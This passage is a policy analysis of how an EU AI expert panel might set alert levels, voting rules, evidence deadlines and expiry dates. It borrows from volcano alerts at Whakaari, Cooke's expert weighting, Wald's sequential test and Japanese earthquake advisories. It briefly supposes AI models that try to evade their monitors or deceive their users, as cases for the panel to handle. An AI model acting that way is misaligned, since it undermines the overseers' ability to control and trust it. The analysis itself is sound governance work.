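The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses four terms: Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning. New Zealand uses numbers from 0 to 5. GeoNet, the country's geological monitoring service, publishes these with the likely hazards at each level. The two scales match roughly as follows.

| State of the volcano | United States | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
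| Background state | Normal | 0 |
| Some unrest | Advisory | 1 |
| Heightened unrest, eruption possible | Watch | 2 |
| Hazardous eruption imminent | Warning | No separate level |
| Minor eruption | Watch if the hazards are limited, otherwise Warning | 3 |
| Moderate or major eruption | Warning | 4 or 5 |

American scientists can issue their highest alert before an eruption if they think a hazardous one is imminent. In New Zealand, levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions that have begun, so level 2 is the highest that scientists can use in advance.

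Scientists in both countries set levels that only describe the volcano, and emergency managers, landowners and airlines decide how to respond. Japan's levels come with instructions, such as to keep away from the crater or to evacuate. A scale with instructions is easier to follow, but it requires the scientists to judge how much disruption a danger justifies.

Both countries have also standardised their scales. In 2006 the USGS replaced its observatories' separate systems with a common one. Carina Fearnley examined this change in a doctoral thesis, *Standardising the USGS Volcano Alert Level System*. New Zealand merged two scales into one in 2014. A common scale is easier to learn, but volcanoes differ in how much notice they give. After the 2019 disaster at Whakaari, the volcanologist Shane Cronin questioned in the Bay of Plenty Times whether a generic scale suited a volcano that changes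 so quickly. An AI panel would face the same problem if it used one scale for both cyberattacks, which can begin within hours of a model's release, and slower dangers such as biological weapons development.

### How scientists choose a level

American volcanologists have few fixed thresholds for changing an alert level. They look at all the monitoring data and the volcano's past behaviour, and usually discuss a change at length before making it, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The art (and science) of assigning volcano alerts levels* (2015). They then publish a notice that explains their reasoning.

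In New Zealand, scientists vote on the volcano alert level. The institute responsible was GNS Science, now part of Earth Sciences New Zealand. Its monitoring group normally met once a week, and any member could call an extra meeting after a significant change, according to 1News' *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption* (2023). If there was no time to meet, the duty officer could set the level alone. The country's separate advisory panel on volcanoes seeks consensus and decides by majority vote if that fails, according to the National Emergency Management Agency's *New Zealand Volcanic Science Advisory Panel (NZVSAP) Terms of Reference* (2023).

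Sally Potter spent three years observing these decisions for a doctoral thesis, *Communicating the status of volcanic activity in New Zealand* (2014), and interviewed 19 scientists and 13 people who used the alerts. Potter and colleagues found that knowing how others would respond to a level could influence the vote. When the evidence was close to the boundary between two levels, some scientists hesitated to vote for the higher one for fear of a false alarm, and waited for confirmation such as signs of shallow magma. Others voted to raise the level as a precaution. The alert level was supposed to describe only the volcano, but it therefore also reflected how much evidence each voter required.

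Potter warned that concern about social and economic effects might delay future increases in the alert level at Taupō, a large volcano beneath a lake in a tourist region. Potter identified 16 episodes of unrest there between 1872 and 2011 and concluded that the scientists could have raised the level in 2008–10. GNS first raised Taupō to level 1 in September 2022, and no eruption followed.

The interviews also led Potter to add a second level of unrest for frequently active volcanoes, which had only one until 2014. One scientist had complained that there was "nowhere to go until it erupts". Potter also tested scales based on the position of the magma, the hazard or the risk to people. Scientists clearly preferred to keep describing visible activity, because it involved less guesswork and they could agree on it sooner. Many people who used the alerts wanted forecasts as well, but the final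 scale left these to the written bulletins, which some users said they often skipped if the level had not changed.

### Whakaari/White Island in 2019

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano 48 kilometres off New Zealand's coast that was popular with tourists. On 18 November 2019, GNS raised its alert level from 1 to 2 because gas output and tremor had increased. In *Whakaari/White Island* (2019), the duty volcanologist, Rosenberg, warned that eruptions might be becoming more likely than normal and could occur with little or no warning. Two weeks later, another bulletin, GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2019), repeated the warning but added that the activity "does not pose a direct hazard to visitors" while it stayed on the far side of the crater lake.

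On 9 December the monitoring group met and voted to stay at level 2. The volcano erupted at 2.11 pm, before GNS had sent the bulletin it had drafted. Of the 47 people on the island, 22 died.

A lower voting threshold would not have produced a higher alert. The night before, scientists had seen vigorous steaming and fresh deposits around the vent, but no eruption. "As it didn't erupt, we didn't raise the alert level," the volcanologist Brad Scott said, according to Newstalk ZB. Even if every scientist had expected an eruption within hours, level 3 would have been incorrect under the definitions.

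The chairman of White Island Tours told the Rotorua Daily Post that level 2 was within the company's operating guidelines and that it dealt more directly with GNS only from level 3. GNS's own staff needed special permission to go within 520 metres of the vent, 1News reported. Webcam images showed tour groups near the crater's edge minutes before the eruption. The same level led to very different precautions, and nobody was responsible for reconciling them. The GNS volcanologist Geoff Kilgour told the Bay of Plenty Times that no government agency would have prevented people from going to the island.

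Three days after the eruption, GNS lowered the level to 2 again because the volcano was no longer erupting, but it still put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50–60%, according to Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019). Level 2 had now applied both on a day when tours ran and on a day when an eruption was at least as likely as not. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reported that many observers were confused.

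The people planning to recover the dead needed a probability. Scientists pooled their judgements and estimated a 4–6% chance that someone would die during a three-hour mission, the volcanologist Nico Fournier said on the podcast No Ordinary Monday. Officials could weigh that figure against the purpose of the trip, which they could not have done with an alert level such as "level 2". The team went ahead on 13 December.

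An automatic alert might have helped before the eruption. A burst of seismic energy preceded it by 17 hours, and researchers calculated that their system would have given 16 hours' notice, according to the University of Auckland's *Eruption alert system would have given 16 hours’ warning at Whakaari* (2020). Tests on past disasters tend to make a system look better than it is, because its designers already know which signals mattered. But an automatic alert could at least prompt the scientists to hold an urgent vote on whether people should leave.

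### How often eruptions follow a raised level

Between 1990 and 2013, observatories in 11 countries raised the alert level in good time before only 19% of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. In 39% of cases they never raised it, and in another 39% they did so only after the eruption had begun. In most of the remaining cases, they raised it but lowered it again too soon. They did better with larger eruptions, giving advance notice of about 30%.

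The record looks better if we count only the alerts. About a third of all raised levels came down again without an eruption. These figures imply roughly 100 alerts before any eruption had started, and an eruption followed about two in five of them within a month. That is a respectable record for a rare event. The other alerts were not all mistakes, because the volcano had become restless. Nobody knows how many restless periods went by without an alert, so we cannot work out a full false alarm rate.

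The observatories' main weakness was therefore failing to warn of eruptions. This supports raising low levels more readily, but better instruments also made a large difference. Observatories gave advance notice of 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers, and of 43% at volcanoes with three or four seismometers and other good equipment. No eruption followed 72% of alerts at volcanoes without local instruments, compared with 33% at the best-monitored volcanoes, of which there were only four. Missed eruptions and false alarms both became less common as the evidence improved, as signal detection theory predicts.

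### Pooling probabilities on Montserrat

Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat expressed their judgements as numbers. The island's Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995 and eventually destroyed the capital, Plymouth. In June 1997, flows of hot gas and rock killed 19 people in an area that the authorities had closed. Officials repeatedly had to decide which parts of the small island people could live in, and the evidence was seldom clear.

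The scientists adopted a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke had developed in the Netherlands, and the island's Scientific Advisory Committee later used it regularly. Members discussed the evidence and then separately estimated the probability of events such as a collapse of the lava dome towards an inhabited valley within a year. The committee combined the estimates, giving more weight to members who had done well on test questions. It then used the results in computer simulations to estimate the risk of death for people in each part of the island.

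In Cooke's method, each expert first answers perhaps ten test questions about quantities whose true values the organisers know. For each, the expert gives a low, middle and high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure 50% of the time and below the high figure 95% of the time. The three figures create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

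The *calibration score* measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern. Let *N* be the number of questions, *s* the share of true values that fell in an interval and *p* the share that should have. The method calculates

2*N* × the sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*),

where an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate *information score* is higher for experts who give narrow ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

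Suppose three experts answer ten test questions and then estimate the probability that an AI model is dangerous. The information scores here are assumed.

| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 58% | 10% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 40% | 20% |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 2% | 60% |

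Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them, so C is overconfident and gets almost no weight. The combined probability is (0.58 × 10%) + (0.40 × 20%) + (0.02 × 60%), or 15%. With equal weights it would be 30%, just above the 29% bar for a withdrawal. Analysts often exclude experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and excluding C would lower the result from 15% to 14%.

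Researchers disagree about whether these weights improve on equal ones. Cooke's early evidence came largely from scoring the weighted forecasts on the same test questions used to set the weights, which favours the method. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested the weights on questions that had been held back and found no clear advantage. Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with 33 newer studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information.

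That result depends on the measure. On the held-back questions, the weighted forecasts did better overall because they were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was about 75% of that of the equally weighted forecasts. A panel deciding whether a probability is above or below a set level may reasonably care more about calibration.

A new AI panel has no record of its members' accuracy, but it could build one with test questions. For example, members could predict how a new model will score on a cybersecurity test whose results are due the following week. But someone who predicts test scores well may be a poor judge of whether a model would evade human control. The panel could calculate both weighted and unweighted averages and treat the weights as important only when the averages fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as they do here.

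### Levels that stay up and steps that people ignore

Officials have good reasons to raise a level and few to lower it, since they will take the blame if disaster follows. In 2002 the United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert with five levels. The national level never fell below the third in the nine years the system was in use, and people had little reason to notice an alert that was always in force. The system that replaced it in 2011 gave each alert an end date.

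Volcanologists can also be slow to lower a level because they lack data. After a later eruption at Whakaari, GNS lowered the level only to 2, partly because it had no real-time monitoring data from the island, 1XX reported. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that level 2 could indicate either a restless volcano or broken instruments. A panel that keeps a level up for lack of evidence should say so, because the remedy is to obtain the evidence.

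Levels based on visible activity are easier to lower. Scientists raised Whakaari to level 3 on 21 October 2026, a day after an observation flight confirmed a continuous ash eruption, according to News Wire's *White Island erupting ash as New Zealand volcano alert rises to 3* (2026). SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) reported that they had lowered it by 3 November because the eruption had ended. An AI panel will seldom see such a clear end to a danger, so it needs to decide in advance what would justify a lower level, such as a fix that passes independent tests.

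People may also ignore the lower steps, as tour operators did at Whakaari. One remedy is to attach a duty to each step, so that even the lowest changes what someone does. Explaining the alert also helps. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that research generally suggests false alarms do not make people less likely to respond appropriately if they understand the basis for the warning. The studies of tornado warnings described earlier had less consistent results.

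### Three levels for an AI model

A panel could use three levels, each with its own evidence bar and measure. The bars for levels 1 and 3 were calculated earlier. The bar for level 2 is based on an assumed loss of 5 for a needless restriction and 50 for a missed warning.

| Level | Probability that the model is dangerous in the way stated | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 2% | The AI Office requests documents and has the model tested |
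| 2 | At least 9% | The provider postpones wider release or disables the riskiest functions during the tests |
| 3 | At least 29% | The Commission decides whether to restrict or withdraw the model |

These levels depend on the probability of harm, so the panel could reach level 3 before anyone was hurt, which New Zealand's scientists could not do at Whakaari. The panel must also be able to skip levels, for example when a provider is about to release a model's weights. When a model has no alert, the panel should avoid calling it safe, since the panel may never have examined it.

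Members could vote on all three levels with a single ballot by naming the highest level they support. The panel would count each vote towards that level and every level below it. Suppose levels 1, 2 and 3 need 20, 31 and 40 votes. If 15 members choose level 3, 20 choose level 2, 17 choose level 1 and eight want no alert, then level 1 has 52 supporters, level 2 has 35 and level 3 has 15. The panel issues a level 2 alert, the highest level to reach its threshold. A yes-or-no vote on withdrawal would have failed by 15 votes to 45, and the AI Office might never have learned that 52 experts wanted at least an inquiry.

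In the EU, the panel could already state a warning level in its justification for a qualified alert. But even level 1 would need 31 votes, and level 2 would depend on the provider's cooperation until the Commission had evaluated the model.

A level 1 alert could lapse after 60 days unless members renewed it, so that it would not stay up indefinitely. Automatic expiry would be dangerous at level 3, where a cancelled meeting could put a withdrawn model back on the market. The panel should have to vote to lower a level 3 alert, and the provider should be able to request that vote once it has new evidence.

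## Deciding when to stop gathering evidence: earthquake warnings

Even with alert levels and expiry dates, panel members still have to decide when to vote. If they wait another month, they will probably make fewer mistakes, but if the model is dangerous, it will stay in use for that month. The EU's regulation leaves the timing to the panel, because it sets deadlines only for the AI Office. Statisticians have worked out how long to keep gathering evidence, and earthquake agencies face the same problem but have only seconds or hours to decide.

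### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way to inspect military supplies with fewer tests. Inspectors usually fixed the number of tests in advance. With Wald's method, the *sequential probability ratio test*, they checked the results after each test and stopped as soon as the evidence was clear enough.

The method uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a model is dangerous than if it is safe. In the earlier example of 60 voters, each yes vote had a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms.

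Let *α* be the share of safe models that the panel is willing to flag, and *β* the share of dangerous models that it is willing to clear. The panel keeps a running total of the log-likelihood and follows three rules:

- Warn when the total reaches ln[(1 − *β*)/*α*].
- Clear the model when the total falls to ln[*β*/(1 − *α*)].
- Collect more evidence while the total lies between these limits.

If both error rates are 5%, the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. Suppose each week of evidence about a dangerous model adds 0.5 to the total on average. The test ends at the upper limit for 95% of dangerous models and at the lower limit for the other 5%, so the average final total is (0.95 × 2.94) − (0.05 × 2.94), or 2.65. At 0.5 a week, the test takes an average of 5.3 weeks.

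The next table keeps missed warnings at 5% and varies the false alarm rate. It assumes that a week of evidence about a safe model subtracts 0.5 on average.

| False alarms accepted | Likelihood ratio needed to warn | Average weeks to decide, dangerous model | Average weeks to decide, safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 4.75 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

If the weekly evidence follows bell curves, a panel that fixed its voting date in advance would need about 10.8 weeks to get both error rates down to 5%, twice as long as with the sequential test. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs less evidence on average than the sequential test. In practice, a panel using the sequential test would take somewhat longer than the table shows, because the last week's evidence usually takes the total past the limit, not exactly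 to it.

The limits do not account for how rare dangerous models are, so the panel still has to compare the result with its evidence bar. If 2% of models are dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability of danger to 28%, just below the 29% bar for a withdrawal. A ratio of 4.75 raises it to almost 9%, about the bar for temporary restrictions. A panel with several alert levels could therefore propose restrictions after about three weeks and keep testing before it considers a withdrawal.

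Gathering evidence faster saves as much time as loosening the standards. If a second team of testers doubled the weekly evidence from 0.5 to 1, the panel would need about 2.7 weeks at the original 5% error rates. But if the two teams' errors weren't independent, the panel would reach a limit sooner and make more mistakes.

### What a week of delay costs

Whether the time saved is worth the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a dangerous model does each week. Take a model that one test has flagged, which in the earlier example has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous. Accepting 20% false alarms instead of 5% saves 2.6 weeks if the model is dangerous and raises the risk of a false alarm by 15 percentage points if it is safe. With *d* as the harm that a dangerous model does in a week, the looser standard is better when

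0.155 × 2.6 × *d* > 0.845 × 0.15 × *C*, or *d* > 0.31 × *C*.

| Measure | Loss from a false alarm (*C*) | Weekly harm above which the looser standard is better | As a share of a total loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| Temporary restriction | 5 | 1.6 | 3% |
| Withdrawal | 20 | 6.2 | 12% |

A panel should therefore quickly ask for an inquiry even if the harm builds up slowly, but it can justify a hasty withdrawal only if the model would do much of its damage within weeks. Releasing a model's weights is an extreme case, and the panel should vote before the release, using whatever evidence it has.

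### Seconds of warning in California and Japan

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, stronger ones. In an *early warning system*, seismometers near the source detect the fast waves, a computer estimates the earthquake's location and size, and the system sends an alert that can arrive before the strong shaking.

Large and small earthquakes begin in much the same way, so a warning system can track an earthquake's growth but cannot predict its final size. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning people could get from an ideal system with no processing delays. Predicting light shaking of 2%g (2% of gravity's acceleration) at a distance of 100 kilometres takes about four seconds. Predicting 10%g at 65 kilometres takes about 18 seconds, and the strong waves travel that far in less than 19 seconds.

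In one scenario, a magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south towards San Francisco. The city's warning time depends on the level of predicted shaking that a user chooses as the threshold for an alert.

| Predicted shaking that triggers the alert | Time until the alert | Magnitude by then | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%g (light) | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
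| 5%g | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10%g | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20%g (very strong) | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

A user who chooses the lowest threshold gains 40 seconds over one who chooses the highest, but also gets alerts for earthquakes that stop growing. Minson and colleagues point out that an earthquake like this is more likely to end early than to keep growing, in which case San Francisco would feel shaking of less than 1%g. An eight-second warning leaves only three seconds to spare if the system takes two seconds to process the data and a person needs three to take cover.

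Earthquake warnings would contain errors even if the estimate of an earthquake's size were perfect, because actual shaking is often twice or half the prediction. Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* that alerts work best overall when they go out for predicted shaking far below the level that causes damage, which gives users many false alerts but the fewest missed ones. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a user who wants an excellent chance of an alert before damaging earthquakes that strike twice a decade should expect about four false alerts in the same ten years. That is worthwhile for anyone who would lose more than twice as much from a missed earthquake as from a false alert. A railway can tolerate false alerts because it can slow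 its trains and speed them up again a minute later, but a factory that needs a day to restart might prefer a higher threshold.

An unnecessary alert may also do less harm to trust if people can see what prompted it. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022) studied thresholds for ShakeAlert, the warning system for the US West Coast, in *How low should we alert?* The best thresholds sent most of the unnecessary alerts to places where people would probably still feel some shaking, and gave the longest warning times.

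Japan also accepts unneeded alerts. On 9 November 2025, its system issued a public warning 16 seconds after detecting the first waves of a magnitude 6.9 earthquake off the north-east coast, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on November 9, 2025* (2025). Eight days later, the authorities still had no reports of damage.

The closest AI equivalent to slowing a train is briefly pausing a model's rollout. A panel could ask for a pause on weak evidence if the provider could resume within days. But while people know within minutes whether an earthquake alert was necessary, a provider might wait weeks for testers to clear its model. The panel should count that whole wait as part of *C*.

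### Japan's timetable for a possible megaquake

Japan also has a slower procedure for deciding whether one large earthquake might set off a larger one. It covers the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off its Pacific coast that has repeatedly produced disastrous earthquakes and tsunamis. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Nankai Trough Earthquake* (2025) sets out when each step should happen.

| Time after the earthquake | What happens |
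|---|---|
| 5 to 30 minutes | The agency announces that it is analysing the event |
| From about 2 hours | After an expert assessment, the agency issues an alert, issues a lower-level advisory or ends the analysis |
| 1 week | The advisory's special measures end, and an alert steps down to the lower level |
| 2 weeks | The special measures that followed an alert end |

The procedure starts when an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.8 strikes in or near the zone, or when instruments suggest that the plates are slipping unusually. An alert requires an earthquake of at least magnitude 8.0 on the plate boundary. Residents who could not escape a tsunami in time then leave their homes for a week. An earthquake of at least magnitude 7.0 in or near the zone, or clear evidence of unusual slip, leads to an advisory, which asks people to check their supplies and evacuation routes.

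The Japanese experts classify an event by published criteria, unlike the commission that met in L'Aquila in 2009. They do not have to agree on whether a megaquake is coming, which nobody can predict, and this is probably why a deadline of a few hours is realistic. The analysis starts at a slightly lower magnitude than the advisory requires, so a low first estimate will not necessarily prevent the experts from meeting.

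The danger can continue after an advisory expires. In 1854, a second great earthquake struck the Nankai Trough about 32 hours after the first, well within the week, but another followed the 1944 earthquake about two years later. People could not have lived under an advisory long enough to cover both cases. For slow slip, which has no clear end, monitoring continues until the slip has settled and then for about as long again as it lasted, according to Osaka City's *Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*.

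### The advisories of 2024 to 2026

The agency first issued the Nankai Trough advisory on 8 August 2024, about two and a half hours after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off the south-western island of Kyushu. The Japan Times (2024) reported that it was the lower of the two levels and that officials expected it to last a week. The expert panel put the chance of a larger earthquake at one in a few hundred, according to ThePrint. Anyone who thinks a warning is worthwhile at one in 300 is treating a missed warning as about 300 times as bad as a false alarm. That is reasonable when people are only asked to pack a bag, but some did far more.

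People bought up emergency food, organisers cancelled events and businesses closed because the warning was ambiguous, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Local authorities closed beaches at the height of the holiday season, some trains ran more slowly, and the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, cancelled a trip to Central Asia. No megaquake followed, and the advisory ended after a week. In July 2025 the government announced plans to expand its guidance on what residents and companies should do, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025).

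The procedure can also end without a warning. In January 2025 another earthquake off Kyushu triggered an analysis, and the experts ended it the same evening because the magnitude was below 7.0.

Japan introduced a similar advisory in 2022 for the coasts of Hokkaido and Sanriku, in the north and north-east. The agency issued it at 2 am on 9 December 2025, less than three hours after a strong earthquake off Aomori (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*). Malay Mail (2025) reported a 1% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within seven days. Officials told the Associated Press that residents reacted calmly. The advisory expired after a week, but the government asked people to stay prepared (Jiji Press, *Japanese Public Urged to Stay Vigilant after Quake Advisory Ends*, 2025). After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off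 Sanriku on 20 April 2026, another advisory covered 182 municipalities for a week (Jiji Press, *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*, 2026).

People may have responded more calmly in December because they had learned what to do during an advisory. But the two responses are hard to compare, because the 2024 advisory affected a more populous coast during a holiday. The absence of a megaquake in those three weeks does not show that the advisories were mistakes. At the stated probabilities, there was only about a 2% chance that a megaquake would follow any of them.

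### A deadline for the panel's own vote

An AI panel could borrow the Japanese timetable with longer intervals. The timetable would start with a defined event, such as a serious incident report, a failed safety test or a request from five members. This trigger should be easier to meet than the standard for a warning, as it is in Japan. Within a day, the chair would tell the AI Office that the panel had opened a case. This notice should stay confidential, because a public one could harm the provider before anyone had examined the evidence.

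The panel would then vote as soon as the evidence reached one of Wald's limits, or on a fixed date if it reached neither. The earlier assumptions give a rough idea of how late that date should be. The table shows how often the panel would be wrong if it simply waited and then voted on the balance of the evidence.

| Weeks before the vote | Error rate, for both dangerous and safe models |
|---|---|
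| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 11 | 5% |

Each extra week of gathering evidence improves the decision less than the one before. Four weeks might be a sensible limit for proposing an inquiry or temporary restrictions, and eight weeks for proposing a withdrawal. The EU's panel held a special meeting about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents on 9 October 2026 and its next regular meeting on 23 November, more than six weeks later. A four-week limit starting at the special meeting would have required a vote by 6 November.

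However, seismometers send their readings automatically, while an AI panel depends on the provider for much of its evidence. If the panel's rules closed unfinished cases at the deadline, a provider could avoid a warning by answering slowly. It would be better for the panel to send the case to the AI Office as a request for an inquiry if the provider has not supplied the documents by then. The threshold for an inquiry is only about 2%, and a model that has triggered a case will usually be above it.

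A deadline can also force members who want more evidence to vote "no", because they have no other option. The ballot could include a third option to postpone the decision to a named date. Members should be able to postpone only once unless new evidence arrives; otherwise the deadline would soon have no effect. The AI Office would have a separate deadline once it received a warning.

### Alerts that lapse unless renewed

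Japan's advisories expire partly because the danger declines with time. A dangerous AI model does not become safer by staying on the market, but an alert about one still needs an expiry date. An expiry date means the panel has to check whether the provider has fixed the problem or replaced the model. It also means that those who want the alert to continue have to act, rather than those who want it to end.

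The proposed 60-day limit for a level 1 alert would work only if renewal took some effort. Members should have to vote again under the original threshold and state what they have learned since the last vote. If a provider has left questions unanswered, the 60-day count should pause until it replies, so that it can't wait for the alert to lapse. For a level 2 alert, the panel could follow the model of Japan's higher level and drop to level 1 for a further period before ending the alert. Japanese officials remind residents that a large earthquake is still possible, and a lapsed alert should carry a similar notice. Otherwise a provider may advertise the lapse as proof of safety.

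When a problem is still developing, the rule for slow slip suggests a better starting point for the 60 days than a fixed date. If testers find that a model tries to evade its monitors, the 60 days could begin when the provider releases a fix. An alert could then last for months if the provider did nothing, but it would end soon after independent tests confirmed that the fix worked.

### How quickly evidence about AI models ages

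Sixty days may be too long if models change quickly. Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, one of the groups that investigated the OpenAI incident, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how fast its models were improving. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. They estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

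If evidence ages in proportion to progress, a test result that used to stay useful for 12 months would now stay useful for about six, or between four and eight within that interval. An alert period of 60 days at the old pace would likewise shrink to 32 days.

These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, so a panel should not assume that every provider's models age at Anthropic's rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Progress on well-specified tasks is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a model can become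 much better at programming without becoming more likely to deceive its users.

Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability probably goes out of date faster than evidence that it has one. If a model cannot help design a pathogen, its successor may be able to within months. Once a model can help, its successor probably can too, unless the provider has added safeguards. A decision not to warn should therefore also expire, and the panel could reopen such cases whenever the provider releases a substantially more capable version.

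Outside reviews can lag behind the models they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, 16 weeks brings as much progress as about seven months used to. In November, a conclusion about the July models was still useful as a record of what the company had missed, but it was a poor guide to the models then in use.

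The ageing of evidence also changes how long a panel should wait before voting. Suppose evidence about a provider's models used to lose half its value in six months. At 1.9 times the pace, that would take about 14 weeks, a loss of roughly 5% a week. The table shows how long average evidence about a dangerous model takes to reach Wald's upper limit if each week adds 0.5 and older evidence loses value. The figures without ageing are slightly higher than the earlier averages because they exclude tests that end early by wrongly clearing a model.

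| Value that evidence loses each week | Weeks to the limit, 5% false alarms | Weeks to the limit, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 20% | Never | 4.4 |

At a loss of 5% a week, ageing adds less than a week even under the stricter standard, so METR's estimate alone is no reason to abandon careful testing. A loss of 20% would be extreme today, but possible if a provider updated its models every few weeks. At that rate, the average total would never rise above 2.5, and only a run of unusually alarming results could carry the total past the stricter limit of 2.94. The panel would have to accept more false alarms or obtain evidence faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Even if that forecast is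 wrong, the pace may change again before anyone amends the panel's rules, so tying expiry dates to new model versions as well as to the calendar would be safer.

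## Setting a deadline for the authority's response

Even when a panel votes quickly, it can wait weeks for the authority to respond. The EU gives the AI Office two weeks to decide on an alert, but the effect of a deadline depends on what happens if the authority misses it.

### Four kinds of deadline

A *target* is a date that an authority promises to meet, while a *legal limit* is one that the law requires it to meet. Under an *act-or-explain duty*, the authority must also give its reasons if it does not follow the warning. A *default measure* takes effect automatically if the authority has not decided in time.

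| Kind of deadline | Example | If the authority is late |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months | It may lose money or goodwill |
| Legal limit | The AI Office has two weeks to decide on an alert | Someone may be able to sue |
| Act or explain | The US transport department has 90 days to accept accident investigators' advice or give reasons for refusing it | It has broken a duty to give reasons |
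| Default measure | The European Commission has 25 working days for its first review of most company mergers | The merger goes ahead |

A legal deadline that nobody enforces can be weaker than a target. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that the US Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14% of the deadlines in environmental laws. No law requires the FDA to meet its ten-month target, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but the agency depends on the fees companies pay in return for quick reviews.

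The AI Office's two-week deadline would be hard to enforce in court. Under the EU treaties, anyone who sues an institution for failing to act must first call on it to act and then wait two months. It is also doubtful that the Scientific Panel could sue, since it is an advisory group within the Commission.

A deadline is stronger if a default measure takes effect when the authority misses it. In 1984 the US Congress set dates after which companies could no longer bury certain hazardous wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. This gave companies that wanted to keep using landfills a reason to press the agency for a decision. The agency issued the last major set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day the final ban was due.

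A default can also reward delay. If an alert lapsed when the AI Office missed its deadline, as the Commission's objections to a merger do, a provider would gain from slowing the office down. Automatically withdrawing the model would cut off its customers because the office lacked staff. An automatic inquiry is easier to defend, because its evidence bar is only about 2% on the earlier assumptions, and an alert supported by 31 experts will usually exceed that.

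### How two weeks can become eight

The AI Office's two-week period can in effect restart when it asks for more information about an alert. The European Commission's regulation does not limit the number of questions or require the office to ask them early.

The table compares a clock that restarts when the office asks the panel a question with one that only pauses while the panel prepares its answer. In both cases, the office always asks on the last day allowed and the panel takes a week to reply.

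| Requests for information | Total time if the clock restarts | Total time if the clock pauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 14 days |
| One | 35 days | 21 days |
| Two | 56 days | 28 days |

The EU's medicines agency has up to 210 days to assess a new drug, and the clock pauses while the company answers questions. For AI alerts, the rules could also require the AI Office to ask its questions in the first five days, so that it has time to use the answers. The office needs to be able to ask questions because otherwise it would have to close any alert that left out an important fact.

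The regulation is also unclear about who should reply. Under it, the AI Office puts its questions to "the requesting member", a phrase that also appears in the article on document requests. A single rapporteur makes those requests, but an alert comes from the whole panel. If members had to approve each answer by vote, answering a simple question could take weeks. The panel's rules of procedure could avoid this by authorising the member who drafted the alert to answer factual questions alone.

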